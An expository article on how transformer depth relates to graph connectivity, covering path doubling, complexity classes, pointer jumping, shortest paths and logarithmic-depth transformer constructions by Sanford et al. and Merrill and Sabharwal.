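# Logarithmic depth and graph connectivity in transformers

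## Graphs, connectivity and what a transformer layer does

Graph connectivity, or reachability, is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one given point of a network, or graph, to another. It is part of routing, navigation and chip design, and of any argument that gets from a premise to a conclusion through a chain of intermediate facts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, passes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or other symbols) through a stack of layers. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one output token. The number of layers, the depth d, is normally the same for easy and hard questions, while paths in a graph can have any length. The depth needed to solve connectivity is therefore a test of how much step-by-step reasoning fits into a single forward pass. Some transformer constructions solve it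 with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the path length, and there are good, though conditional, reasons to think that the depth cannot grow more slowly.

### A small graph, and the same graph as an argument

A graph consists of vertices and edges, each edge linking two vertices. A directed edge can be followed in only one direction, while an undirected edge can be followed in both. A path is a sequence of edges in which each edge starts where the previous one ended, and a hop is a step along one edge.

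One example is a directed graph with six vertices, numbered 1 to 6, and five edges: 1→2, 2→3, 1→4, 4→5 and 6→2. A path of two hops leads from 1 to 3. No path leads from 6 to 5, because the only edge out of 6 goes to 2, the only edge out of 2 goes to 3, and 3 has no outgoing edges. If the edges had no direction, 6–2–1–4–5 would be a path of four hops from 6 to 5.

The distance between two vertices is the number of hops in the shortest path between them. The diameter D of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected vertices. Here D is 2 if we follow the arrowheads and 4 if we ignore them.

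*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar et al., 2024) gives an example in English with exactly these edges. If Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded (1→2), and if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver (2→3). Mammals also have fur (1→4), whatever has fur sheds (4→5), and birds are warm-blooded (6→2). Proving that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal, means finding the path from 1 to 3, where each hop applies one "if A then B" rule. There is no path from 6 to 5, so these rules can't be used to prove that a bird sheds.

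Chaining rules is equivalent to graph connectivity only when each rule has a single premise. A rule like "if A and B, then C" cannot be represented by a single edge, and chaining such rules is a harder problem (the satisfiability of Horn clauses). *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) lists this among the problems that logarithmic depth probably cannot solve.

### Tokens, attention and layers

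A transformer keeps one vector of m numbers for each input token, where m is the width. Each vector initially encodes the token's symbol and its position in the sequence. Every layer then updates all the vectors in two stages.

The first stage is attention. Three matrices, whose entries training has set, turn the vector of each token into a query, a key and a value. For token i, the attention head multiplies the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every token j, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

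w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

Attention then averages all the values using these weights, and the layer adds the result to the vector of token i. The second stage is a small feedforward network, which recomputes each vector separately. Information therefore passes between tokens only through attention.

If one key fits the query far better than all the others, the average is practically the value of that one token, so the head performs a lookup. If several keys fit equally well, the head returns the plain mean of their values. When those values are zeros and ones, the mean is above zero exactly when at least one of them is 1, so the head computes a logical "or" over many tokens in a single step.

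A layer usually has several heads side by side, each with its own three matrices, so a token can collect information from several places at once. Theorists commonly limit the precision of each number to about log N bits for an input of N tokens. This is enough to write down the position of any token, which takes 20 bits for a million tokens. If the number of bits were fixed instead, a fixed-depth transformer could compute no more than a class of circuits that can't even take a majority vote over the input.

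Theoretical models of the transformer idealise different parts of it. Merrill and Sabharwal replace the smooth weights above with a rule that splits all the weight evenly among the best-scoring tokens. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, keep the smooth weights but let the query, key, value and output functions be arbitrary functions of a single vector. Allowing arbitrary functions strengthens any proof that a task is impossible, since a real network can do no more, but weakens any construction, which may rely on a function that no feedforward network of reasonable size computes. It also requires a limit on the width m, because if m were as large as N, one token could gather the entire input and compute the answer alone, and depth would no longer matter.

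Most language models also apply a causal mask, which lets token i attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This is awkward for graphs, because an edge early in the input never receives information from a later one. Saparov and colleagues train without a mask because they present the edges in random order. Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity construction uses both masked and unmasked heads.

Within a layer, all tokens update in parallel, using only the vectors from the previous layer. A computation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. A longer input allows more parallel work, but a transformer with d layers still has only d rounds of exchange between tokens. A recurrent network instead reads its tokens one after another, so it performs N sequential steps on an input of N tokens, with little parallel work in each step.

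### Two ways of writing a graph as input

An edge list gives the two endpoints of each edge in turn. Sanford and colleagues use this form, which takes 2|E| tokens for a graph with |E| edges. The example above becomes 1 2 2 3 1 4 4 5 6 2, which is ten tokens. A question about a particular pair needs two more, for the start and the target.

The adjacency matrix is a table with one row and one column per vertex. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge leads from i to j, and 0 otherwise. With one token per entry, a graph with n vertices takes n² tokens. The example has six vertices, so its matrix takes 36 tokens, five of which are ones. For a graph with 1,000 vertices and 2,000 edges, the edge list takes 4,000 tokens and the matrix takes a million.

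Merrill and Sabharwal start from the matrix and add n³ padding tokens, blank positions in which the model can store intermediate results. They then represent the start and the target by repeating a symbol as many times as the vertex's number. For n = 6, asking whether vertex 1 leads to vertex 3 takes 36 + 216 + 1 + 3 = 256 tokens. A more compact variant makes each row of the matrix a single token, so the input has n tokens of n numbers each.

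These differences change what "logarithmic" means by at most a constant factor, since log n² is 2 log n and log n³ is 3 log n, but they greatly change the memory and computing time. *Lost in Tokenization* (Bechler-Speicher, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that an encoding that contains partial answers can also change the required depth, so any claim about depth depends on the encoding. One of the paper's tasks is to decide whether some walk of k hops leads from a vertex back to itself. If the tokens are adjacency rows, this takes a depth of at least order log k, assuming a standard conjecture holds. If each token instead lists the probabilities that a random walk from its vertex is back there after 1, 2, 3 and more steps, a constant number of layers is enough, because the input nearly contains the answer. However, such tokens do not determine the graph.

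The graph may also be left out of the input. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) supplies the links as separate training examples, so the model has to store the graph in its weights. The results on logarithmic depth instead concern a new graph given in the input.

### How hard connectivity is

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Some classes are defined using circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, much as a transformer's depth is its number of layers.

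TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a set value. Transformers of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve only problems in TC0. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs can solve when depth grows at most logarithmically with input length. TC1 also allows logarithmic depth, but its circuits use threshold gates.

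Two further classes limit memory. L is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a working memory of order log n bits, enough for a fixed number of pointers into the input. NL gives the machine the same memory but lets it guess, and counts the answer as yes if some series of guesses leads to yes. Directed connectivity is in NL because the machine only needs to store the current vertex and a step counter. At each step it guesses the next vertex and checks that the edge exists, and it stops after n steps. On a graph with a million vertices, each of the two stored numbers takes about 20 bits.

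Directed connectivity is also complete for NL, which means that every other problem in the class translates into it. For any machine with logarithmic memory, the translation builds a graph whose vertices are the machine's possible states (memory content and position in the input) and whose edges are its legal steps. A memory of order log n bits has only polynomially many possible contents, so the graph has polynomial size. The machine can accept exactly when a path leads from its starting state to an accepting one. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) points out that each entry of the graph's adjacency matrix is a constant, an input bit or the negation of an input bit, so a constant-depth circuit can do the translation. If TC0 contained directed connectivity, it would therefore contain all of NL.

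For undirected graphs the guessing is unnecessary. Omer Reingold proved that logarithmic memory suffices without it, and undirected connectivity is complete for L. The classes line up as follows:

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ TC1

Both forms of connectivity are above TC0 and within TC1, the class that logarithmic depth suggests, but it is not known whether the classes in this chain are different. Choudhury, Gupta and Tewari (2026), in *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs*, still describe L versus NL as a big open question, and nobody has separated TC0 from L either. Even for threshold circuits of depth two, it remains a major open problem to prove that some explicitly given problem needs more than polynomial size, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that random choices add nothing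 to the power of logarithmic memory, one of several results that Fortnow (2026) lists in *Open No More*. The proof does not settle whether guessing adds power, which is the L versus NL question.

### Expressible and learnable

A task is expressible if some setting of a transformer's weights solves it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. The classes above concern only expressibility. A construction proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

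Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained transformers with four layers, width 256 and four heads on a range of tasks, with inputs of size 8 to 256 and up to 65,536 training examples. They counted a task as solved at a given size if at least one of five runs closed 90% of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy. The models failed at both directed and undirected connectivity as the graphs grew. They also failed at a much easier task, deciding whether a given edge is in the graph, which is a lookup that a few attention steps can express. Failure in training is therefore weak evidence of a depth limit.

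Success on small graphs can be misleading, because a large enough model can memorise a table of answers for any one input size n. Statements about expressibility avoid this problem by describing what happens as n grows without bound while the model stays fixed, or while its depth grows at a stated rate.

### One hop per layer

The simplest way to solve connectivity with a transformer is the search a person would do by hand, which marks the start node, then every node one hop away, then every node two hops away, and so on.

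Each vertex has one token. The token's vector holds a one-bit mark and a list of the vertices with an edge into that vertex (a column of the adjacency matrix), plus the vertex itself. At first only the start vertex has a mark of 1. In every layer, the attention head at vertex v spreads its weight evenly over the vertices on v's list and averages their marks. If the average is above zero, the feedforward network sets v's mark to 1. Because v is on its own list, a mark of 1 never reverts to 0. The smallest average above zero is 1/n, so about log n bits of precision are enough to distinguish it from zero.

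After r layers, the marked vertices are exactly those within r hops of the start. In the example, a search from 1 marks 2 and 4 in the first layer and 3 and 5 in the second, and never marks 6. If the edges are undirected, a search from 6 needs four layers to reach 5. In general, the method needs D layers, plus one to copy the target's mark to the output.

Advancing one hop per layer is adequate on graphs with many shortcuts, where the diameter D is small. But a chain of 1,000 vertices has a diameter of 999, and a model with 80 layers, such as Llama 3.1 70B, would cover only about 80 hops. Graph neural networks that pass messages only along the graph's edges have the same limit. A transformer can avoid it because its attention can connect any two tokens, whether or not an edge joins their vertices. Path doubling uses this to join stretches of path that earlier layers have found, so the distance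 covered can double with every layer.

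## Path doubling: how known paths are joined into longer ones

The one-hop search is slow because each layer extends a known path by only one edge. Path doubling joins the known path to a second one, which may be just as long. If one path of 64 hops leads from a to b and another of 64 hops leads from b to c, one step establishes a path of 128 hops from a to c. The path from b to c must already be known, so the method collects paths between all pairs of vertices, including many that turn out to be irrelevant to the question.

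### The recurrence and its proof

Let Bᵣ(i, j) stand for what the method has established about vertices i and j after r rounds, either true or false.

- B₀(i, j) is true if i = j or an edge leads from i to j.
- Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) is true if some vertex k exists for which Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j) are both true.

Induction on r shows that Bᵣ(i, j) is true exactly when a path of at most 2ʳ hops leads from i to j. For r = 0, this holds because a path of at most one hop is either a single edge or the empty path from a vertex to itself, and B₀ is defined to be true in exactly these two cases.

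Now suppose that the claim holds for r. If Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) is true, there is a k with a path of at most 2ʳ hops from i to k and another of at most 2ʳ hops from k to j. Joined together, they make a path from i to j of at most 2ʳ⁺¹ hops. Conversely, suppose there is a path from i to j with ℓ hops, where ℓ is at most 2ʳ⁺¹, and let k be the vertex ⌊ℓ/2⌋ hops from i along this path. The parts before and after k have ⌊ℓ/2⌋ and ⌈ℓ/2⌉ hops, both at most 2ʳ. Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j) are therefore both true, which makes Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) true.

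The condition "i = j" is essential because it lets either half of a path be shorter than 2ʳ hops, or empty. Without it, Bᵣ would include only paths of exactly 2ʳ hops, and a vertex three hops away would be missed for every r.

Path doubling needs ⌈log₂ D⌉ rounds, the smallest r for which 2ʳ is at least the diameter D. If D is unknown, ⌈log₂(n − 1)⌉ rounds are enough for a graph with n vertices, because a shortest path visits no vertex twice. A chain of 1,000 vertices takes ten rounds, compared with 999 for the one-hop search, and a chain of a million takes twenty. Extra rounds do not change the result, because once a round adds nothing, no later round will.

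### Nine vertices and a dead end

The example graph is a directed path 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9 with a dead-end side branch 3→10→11. For each vertex i, the table lists every vertex j for which Bᵣ(i, j) is true.

| Vertex | Start (up to 1 hop) | Round 1 (up to 2) | Round 2 (up to 4) | Round 3 (up to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1–3 | 1–5, 10, 11 | 1–11 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2–4, 10 | 2–6, 10, 11 | 2–11 |
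| 3 | 3, 4, 10 | 3–5, 10, 11 | 3–7, 10, 11 | 3–11 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 4–6 | 4–8 | 4–9 |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 5–7 | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| 6 | 6, 7 | 6–8 | 6–9 | 6–9 |
| 7 | 7, 8 | 7–9 | 7–9 | 7–9 |
| 8 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10, 11 | 10, 11 | 10, 11 | 10, 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Each entry is the union of several entries from the column before it. For example, vertex 1 has the set {1, 2, 3} in round 1, so its round 2 set is the union of the round 1 sets of vertices 1, 2 and 3. These are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4, 10} and {3, 4, 5, 10, 11}, and their union is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 11}.

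Vertex 9 is eight hops from vertex 1 and enters vertex 1's set in round 3. The only possible midpoint is vertex 5, which is four hops from each. A one-hop search from vertex 1 would reach vertex 5 only at its fourth step, but with doubling, vertex 5's set already contains vertex 9 after two rounds. Doubling therefore has to treat all vertices as starting points, even when the question concerns only one.

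The dead end uses memory but adds no rounds. Vertices 10 and 11 stay in the sets of vertices 1, 2 and 3 until the end, although neither leads to 9. The recurrence doesn't remove them, because a branch that is useless for reaching one target may be the only way to another.

### Repeated squaring of a matrix

If we write Bᵣ as a table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each vertex, the recurrence is a matrix product. The ordinary product of Bᵣ with itself has the entry

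Σₖ Bᵣ(i, k) · Bᵣ(k, j)

in row i and column j. It counts the midpoints that connect i to j. In round 3 of the example the count is 1 for the pair (1, 9), with midpoint 5, and 2 for the pair (1, 8), with midpoints 4 and 5. Replacing every positive count by 1 turns the sum into "or" and the product into "and", which gives Bᵣ₊₁. Each round squares the matrix, so after r rounds it is B₀ raised to the power 2ʳ. Multiplying by B₀ in every round, in place of Bᵣ, would extend the paths by one hop at a time, and we would be back at the one-hop search.

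Merrill and Sabharwal's construction splits each squaring into two steps. The first computes the "and" for every triple (i, k, j), and the second takes the "or" over all k for each pair (i, j). Their input includes n³ padding tokens because there are n³ triples.

Combining the n inputs of that "or" takes about log₂ n levels of two-input gates, so a circuit built from such gates has depth of order (log n)² for all the squarings together. A gate with unlimited inputs can combine them in one level, and an attention head can do so in one layer. Repeated squaring therefore shows that connectivity is in TC1, but it does not show that connectivity is in NC1.

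Doubling takes fewer rounds but more total work. Computed directly, one squaring takes n³ "and" operations, which is a billion for a graph with 1,000 vertices, and ten squarings take ten billion. If the graph has 2,000 edges, an ordinary search from one start vertex looks at each edge once and finishes after a few thousand steps, nearly all of them in sequence. Faster methods of matrix multiplication reduce the exponent in n³. OpenAI proved in autumn 2026 that the best achievable exponent is exactly 9/4, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit algorithm for integer matrices that comes arbitrarily close to it, though with constants far too large for practical use. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that the lower bound counts arithmetic operations, so there may still be faster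 algorithms for graph problems that use other methods.

### Older algorithms built on the same idea

Path doubling is much older than the transformer. In parallel computing its simplest form is called pointer jumping. Every vertex of a linked list stores a pointer to its successor, and the last vertex points to itself. In each round, every vertex replaces its pointer by the pointer of the vertex it points to:

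next(v) ← next(next(v))

On the chain from 1 to 9, the pointer of vertex 1 moves from 2 to 3, then to 5, then to 9. James Wyllie used these jumps in 1979 to compute each vertex's distance from the end of the list. Every vertex also stores a counter, which starts at 1 (0 for the last vertex). Before each jump, a vertex increases its counter by the counter of the vertex it points to. The counter of vertex 1 goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. The counter of vertex 6 goes from 1 to 2 and 3, because its last jump covers only one hop.

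Pointer jumping works only if all vertices read the old pointers before any of them writes a new one. On a parallel computer the programmer must ensure this, but in a transformer it happens automatically because all tokens in a layer read the vectors that the previous layer produced.

In 1986, Hillis and Steele described parallel prefix sums, which apply the same scheme to a sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and any associative operation (one where the placement of brackets does not affect the result). Each position combines its value with the one 1 place to its left, then 2 places, then 4, and after about log₂ n rounds it holds the combination of all values up to that point. Merrill and Sabharwal use such schemes to show that if b transformer layers can carry out an associative operation once, then on the order of b log n layers can combine n values. Matrix multiplication is associative, so multiplying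 n different matrices together also takes about log₂ n rounds, with many products in each. Path doubling is the special case in which all the matrices are the same, so each round needs only one product.

Walter Savitch used the midpoint in 1970 to save memory instead of time. To decide whether a path of at most 2ʳ hops leads from i to j, his algorithm tries every vertex k in turn and checks whether paths of at most 2ʳ⁻¹ hops lead from i to k and from k to j. It does these two checks recursively, one after the other, and reuses the memory. On a graph with 1,000 vertices, the recursion is ten levels deep and each level stores three ten-bit vertex numbers. That takes about 300 bits, compared with a million for the table in the doubling method. But the doubling method computes each answer once per round and keeps it, while Savitch's algorithm discards every intermediate answer and may have to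 recompute it. Each call can make up to 2,000 further calls, so the worst case is around 10³³ calls.

### One pointer per vertex, or a whole set

Pointer jumping needs little memory because each vertex stores only one vertex number, which takes 10 bits in a graph with 1,000 vertices, and this amount does not grow from round to round. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant width is enough for a task of this type, which involves following a single chain.

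Keeping one pointer per vertex fails when the graph branches. In the example, vertex 3 has edges to 4 and 10. If it keeps only the pointer to 10, the pointers of vertices 1, 2 and 3 all end up at 11, and the path to 9 is lost. If it keeps both, the number of pointers can double with every round. In general, each vertex in a branching graph must store the set of vertices it is known to reach, which takes n bits in a graph of n vertices. A transformer can store each set in one token's vector, which must then be wide, or spread the sets over n² tokens that hold one bit each.

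Undirected graphs are an exception because reachability in them is symmetric. Two vertices can reach each other exactly when they are in the same component, so a single label per vertex, such as the lowest vertex number in its component, encodes the entire reachable set. The parallel connectivity algorithm that Yossi Shiloach and Uzi Vishkin published in 1982 takes this approach, alternating pointer jumping with steps that attach one tree of pointers to another. Directed graphs have no such label. In the example, the reachable sets of vertices 4 and 10 have no member in common, yet the reachable set of vertex 3 contains both sets.

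The known transformer constructions reflect this difference. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) sort graph tasks by the size of transformer that solves them. Their logarithmic-depth construction for undirected connectivity has a width of order N^ε, where N is the size of the graph and ε can be any small positive constant. For directed reachability, the width is of order N^(1/2+ε). Whether the larger width is necessary is an open question.

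### Shortest paths

A small change to the recurrence turns it into a method for finding distances. In place of true or false, the table holds a number Tᵣ(i, j), which starts at 0 if i = j, at the length of the edge if there is one from i to j, and at infinity otherwise. "And" becomes addition, and "or" becomes the minimum:

Tᵣ₊₁(i, j) = minₖ [ Tᵣ(i, k) + Tᵣ(k, j) ]

The same induction shows that Tᵣ(i, j) is the length of the shortest path from i to j with at most 2ʳ hops. The operation that computes Tᵣ₊₁ from Tᵣ is called the min-plus or tropical product. A faster way to compute this product gives a faster algorithm for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of vertices. *Faster all-pairs shortest paths via circuit complexity* (Williams, 2013) obtains a faster algorithm this way.

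If edges have different lengths, the diameter in hops no longer determines when to stop. Suppose an edge of length 5 leads from a to c, while a→b and b→c each have length 1. The table starts with a distance of 5 from a to c, and the first round corrects it to 2, even though c is one hop from a. As long as no length is negative, ⌈log₂(n − 1)⌉ rounds are still enough.

To recover the route as well as the distance, the method stores, for each pair (i, j), the first vertex after i on the best path found so far. Whenever a midpoint k gives a shorter path from i to j, the method replaces the first step towards j with the first step towards k. In a graph with 1,000 vertices and edges of equal length, each pair then needs about 20 bits, ten for the distance and ten for the first step, compared with one bit for reachability alone.

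These numbers are needed to choose the shortest route, because the yes-or-no reachability table records only whether a route exists. If the worked example also had an edge from 11 to 9, the branch would no longer be a dead end, and a traveller at vertex 3 could reach 9 in six hops through 4 or three hops through 10. The finished reachability table would contain a 1 for both (4, 9) and (10, 9), so the traveller could use it to avoid dead ends but not to choose between 4 and 10. The distance table would contain 5 for (4, 9) and 2 for (10, 9), which shows that the route through 10 is shorter.

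The tables from earlier rounds also give the distance between two nodes to within a factor of two, because a pair that first becomes true in round r is more than 2ʳ⁻¹ and at most 2ʳ hops apart. If the method has kept all the tables, it can find the exact distance from a start s to a target t in about log₂ n further steps. It begins with the set {s} and goes through the tables from last to first. At the table for round r, it extends the set by up to 2ʳ hops unless this would bring in t. The distance is one more than the total number of hops added. In the extended example, with s = 3 and t = 9, the method rejects eight hops and four hops, accepts two and rejects one more, so the distance is 2 + 1 = 3.

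Attention is also suited to finding the minimum. If a midpoint's score falls as the combined distance through it rises, the head puts most of its weight on the midpoint with the shortest combined distance. Merrill and Sabharwal use a similar tie-breaking term elsewhere in their work, for a head that has to find the nearest multiple of a given number. With smooth attention weights, a difference of one hop must change the score by at least about log n, or the many worse midpoints can together outweigh the best. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues put finding shortest paths in the same class as directed reachability, so the depths the two tasks require differ by at most a constant factor.

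### Why attention can double and message passing cannot

Two changes turn a layer of the one-hop search into a round of doubling. First, the attention head at vertex v averages lists instead of one-bit marks. It takes the list of each vertex on v's own list, written as a row of zeros and ones. Second, v's list changes at each layer instead of staying fixed. The feedforward network turns every positive entry of the average into a 1, and the result is v's list for the next layer. As the list grows, the head can read from more distant vertices. In round 3 of the example, the head at vertex 1 reads directly from vertex 5, four hops away.

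This is possible because attention is not restricted to the graph's edges. Sanford and colleagues describe this as rewiring the graph in every layer. After one round of doubling, vertices that were two hops apart are effectively neighbours, and the rewired graph has half the diameter of the old graph, rounded up.

A message-passing graph neural network has fixed connections between vertices. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, defines it as a network in which every vertex receives messages from its neighbours at each layer and computes a new vector from their sum. Information therefore travels at most one hop per layer, as in the one-hop search, however wide the network is.

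A small diameter does not remove the difficulty. Loukas considers a graph of n vertices in which the input marks some of the edges, and the network has to decide whether the marked part is connected. For some graphs, the depth d and the width m must satisfy

d · √m ≥ c · √n / log n

for some constant c, and d must also be at least of the order of the diameter. The bound carries over from a 2012 theorem about computers that exchange short messages over a network. The hard graphs in that theorem consist of roughly √n parallel paths, each roughly √n hops long, with a shallow tree connecting them. The tree keeps the diameter down to about log n. But information from one end of the paths must either travel their full length or squeeze through the few edges near the root of the tree, and a limited width means that only a little gets through per layer. On graphs of this type, even estimating the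 length of a shortest path to within a constant factor takes the same depth.

Sanford and colleagues restate the bound using the number of edges, N. As n vertices can have up to about n²/2 edges, √n is at least about N^(1/4), and the condition becomes

depth × √width ≥ about N^(1/4),

leaving out logarithmic factors. With a width of N^ε, a message-passing network needs a depth of about N^(1/4−ε/2), while a transformer of that width needs only logarithmic depth. It can solve the task with the marked edges by ignoring all the others.

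The bound is asymptotic and weak at moderate sizes. For a million vertices, √n / log₂ n is about 50, so with the unknown constant set to 1, the bound requires only five layers at width 100. On long chains, the diameter is a much more serious obstacle. Loukas also notes that the bounds are worst-case results, and that networks with a shared global state, or with messages that cross several hops per layer, do not directly fit the definition. A network that passes messages between all pairs of vertices and takes the original edges as data is essentially a transformer.

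The difference between transformers and graph networks is smaller in training. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues compared them on the connectivity task of GraphQA, a benchmark of graph questions. With 1,000 training examples, a transformer with 60 million parameters reached 92.9% accuracy, slightly below the two best graph networks at 94.0% and 93.8%. With 100,000 examples, the transformer rose to 98.0%, while the graph networks stayed at 94.4% and 94.0%. The graph networks barely improved with a hundred times more data, as one would expect if their architecture is the limit, but accuracy over the whole benchmark is not enough to tell whether long paths caused the errors. When training data were scarce, graph networks did better than transformers on simpler tasks that involve only a vertex and its neighbours, because their fixed connections match the structure of those tasks.

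## Transformers built to solve connectivity in logarithmic depth

Path doubling was designed for parallel computers. Running it on a transformer requires deciding which token stores each intermediate result and how attention brings together the results that a step combines. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can imitate any algorithm from a well-studied model of computer clusters, then used a connectivity algorithm from the literature on that model. Merrill and Sabharwal directly constructed a transformer that repeatedly squares the reachability table, which gives an exact number of layers. Neither proof relies on a conjecture, but both show only that suitable weights exist.

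### Many machines with small memories

Massively parallel computation (MPC) is a simplified model of systems such as MapReduce, which spread a data set over many computers. The input consists of N words, each about log N bits long, which is enough to store one vertex number. Each machine can store only S words, where S grows like N^δ for some constant δ below 1, so no machine can hold the whole input.

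The computation proceeds in rounds. In each round, every machine computes any function of its memory and sends messages totaling at most S words. Each machine can also receive at most S words. All messages arrive at the same time and replace the old contents of memory, so a machine can keep data only by sending it to itself. An algorithm's complexity is the number of rounds, R, regardless of the amount of local computation.

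Some tasks need only a few rounds. An input of a million words with S = 100 requires at least 10,000 machines. If one machine sends a word to 100 others, and each of these sends it to 100 more, the word reaches 10,000 machines in two rounds. Sorting and computing running totals also take a constant number of rounds, according to Sanford and colleagues. Finding the connected components of an undirected graph takes O(log D) rounds, or at most a fixed multiple of log D.

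The component algorithm, which Coy and Czumaj published in 2022, combines path doubling with merging. Each vertex keeps a list of vertices it can reach and extends that list with the lists of those vertices. These lists would soon outgrow the memory. When a vertex's list has filled its share of the memory, the algorithm makes some vertices leaders, merges the others into leaders they can reach, and continues on the smaller graph, where each remaining vertex has a larger share. Merging is safe only in an undirected graph, where a vertex and its leader can reach the same vertices.

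### How one attention layer delivers the messages

Sanford and colleagues represent each machine with one token. In their model, the functions that produce a token's query, key and value can be arbitrary, so they can carry out the machine's local computation. Attention only has to deliver the messages, and a single layer can deliver all the messages in a round.

The head first solves a task called sparse propagation. Token i holds a vector zᵢ and a list of at most S destinations, and token j has to receive the average of the vectors of all tokens that list j. Each position's query is a fixed code of length of order S log N. These codes are so nearly perpendicular that any list of up to S positions has a matching key, which scores 1 with every position on the list and clearly less with all others. Multiplying the scores by a large enough factor makes token j's attention weights on tokens that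 don't list it negligible.

However, token j receives an average of everything its senders sent, including messages meant for other machines. To keep the messages apart, each sender divides its vector into slots and writes every message into several of them. Each copy is a packet containing the message, the sender, the destination and a validity mark of 1. A fixed table assigns slots to each pair of sender and destination. If two of a sender's own messages are assigned the same slot, the sender leaves it blank.

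Suppose machines 1 and 3 both send messages to machine 2. Machine 2 receives the average of their vectors, so it doubles every number to recover the sum, then checks the validity mark in each slot. A mark of 0 means the slot is blank, 1 means a packet has arrived intact, and 2 means two packets have collided and are unreadable. In the example that Sanford and colleagues draw, four slots are intact, two contain collisions and one is blank. Machine 2 reads the intact packets and keeps those with its own number as the destination. It can work out how many senders there were because the smallest nonzero mark in the average is 1 divided by that number.

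The method works only if every message has at least one slot to itself. A machine receives messages from at most S senders, each with at most S messages, so at most S² packets can collide. By choosing whether to use each table entry at random, with probability 1/(S² + 1), Sanford and colleagues show that 24 S⁴ ln N slots are enough for a suitable table to exist.

### What the simulation costs

An MPC algorithm with R rounds becomes a transformer with R + 1 layers. The first layer gathers the input words onto the tokens that represent machines, and the last spreads the output over the tokens again. If each machine has S words of memory, the width is of order S⁴ log N, so a transformer of width N^ε can simulate only machines with a little less than N^(ε/4) words of memory.

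Together with the component algorithm, this gives the main result. For any constant ε between 0 and 1, there is a transformer that finds the connected components of every graph with O(N) vertices and edges and components of diameter at most D. It has depth O(log D), width O(N^ε) and O(log log N) heads per layer, and needs no padding tokens. The same method constructs a spanning forest, a set of edges that connects each component without forming a cycle. If the edges have lengths and the forest must have the smallest possible total length, the depth depends on the diameter of the forest, which can be much larger than that of the graph.

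The construction uses several heads because messages differ in length. A machine may send one message of S words or S messages of one word. If a single head handled both cases, every slot would need room for S words, and the width would grow with S⁵. Sanford and colleagues instead sort the messages by length and give each class its own head. A machine can send only a few long messages, so the heads for long messages need fewer slots. Each class's upper limit is twice the cube of the previous one, which gives limits of 2, 16, 8,192 and about a trillion words, so four heads are enough for any realistic input.

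The width is a more serious problem. For a million tokens and S = 10, the formula gives 3.3 million slots, each holding several numbers. A single token would then have room for the entire input, which the limit on width is meant to prevent. The theorem describes what happens as N grows to infinity, and its constants make it useless for designing a real network.

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues later reduced the width to N^δ′, for any δ′ larger than the memory exponent δ, with a single head. They let each machine communicate with only a few others per round, and send each message in stages, first to a large group of machines that includes the destination and then to smaller and smaller groups. This takes more layers, and their bound multiplies the number of rounds by a factor of order 1/ρ², where ρ must be less than a quarter of δ′ − δ. If δ is 0.1 and δ′ is 0.2, then 1/ρ² is more than 1,600.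 The depth is still O(log D), but with a far larger constant.

The result also assumes logarithmic precision and arbitrary functions of a single token, and these functions may differ by position and by N. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues left open whether feedforward networks of limited size could replace these functions. Because the multiple of log D is unspecified, we can't calculate from the theorem how many layers a graph with 1,000 vertices needs.

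Sanford and colleagues suspected that the routing might require ordinary attention, which compares every token with every other. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) shows that a faster, approximate form of attention can also imitate MPC algorithms, in depth proportional to the number of rounds. Conversely, MPC machines can imitate transformers, which is the basis of the argument that connectivity needs logarithmic depth.

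### Seventeen layers of preparation

Merrill and Sabharwal assume much less about what happens at each token. They use ordinary feedforward networks, and one set of weights works for graphs of every size. Their looped transformer applies 17 initial layers, then repeats the same two-layer block ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, then applies one final layer. It handles both directed and undirected graphs, since an undirected edge is equivalent to two directed ones.

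The n² tokens of the adjacency matrix store the reachability table. The token for row i and column j holds the bit Bᵣ(i, j). Each of the n³ padding tokens belongs to a triple (i, k, j) and stores a bit Cᵣ₊₁(i, k, j), which is 1 if both Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j) are 1.

At first, however, a token contains no information about which pair or triple it belongs to. In the graph with eleven vertices from the previous section, the 20th token is the entry in row 2 and column 9, but the input contains only its value, 0 or 1. Most of the initial layers compute these coordinates.

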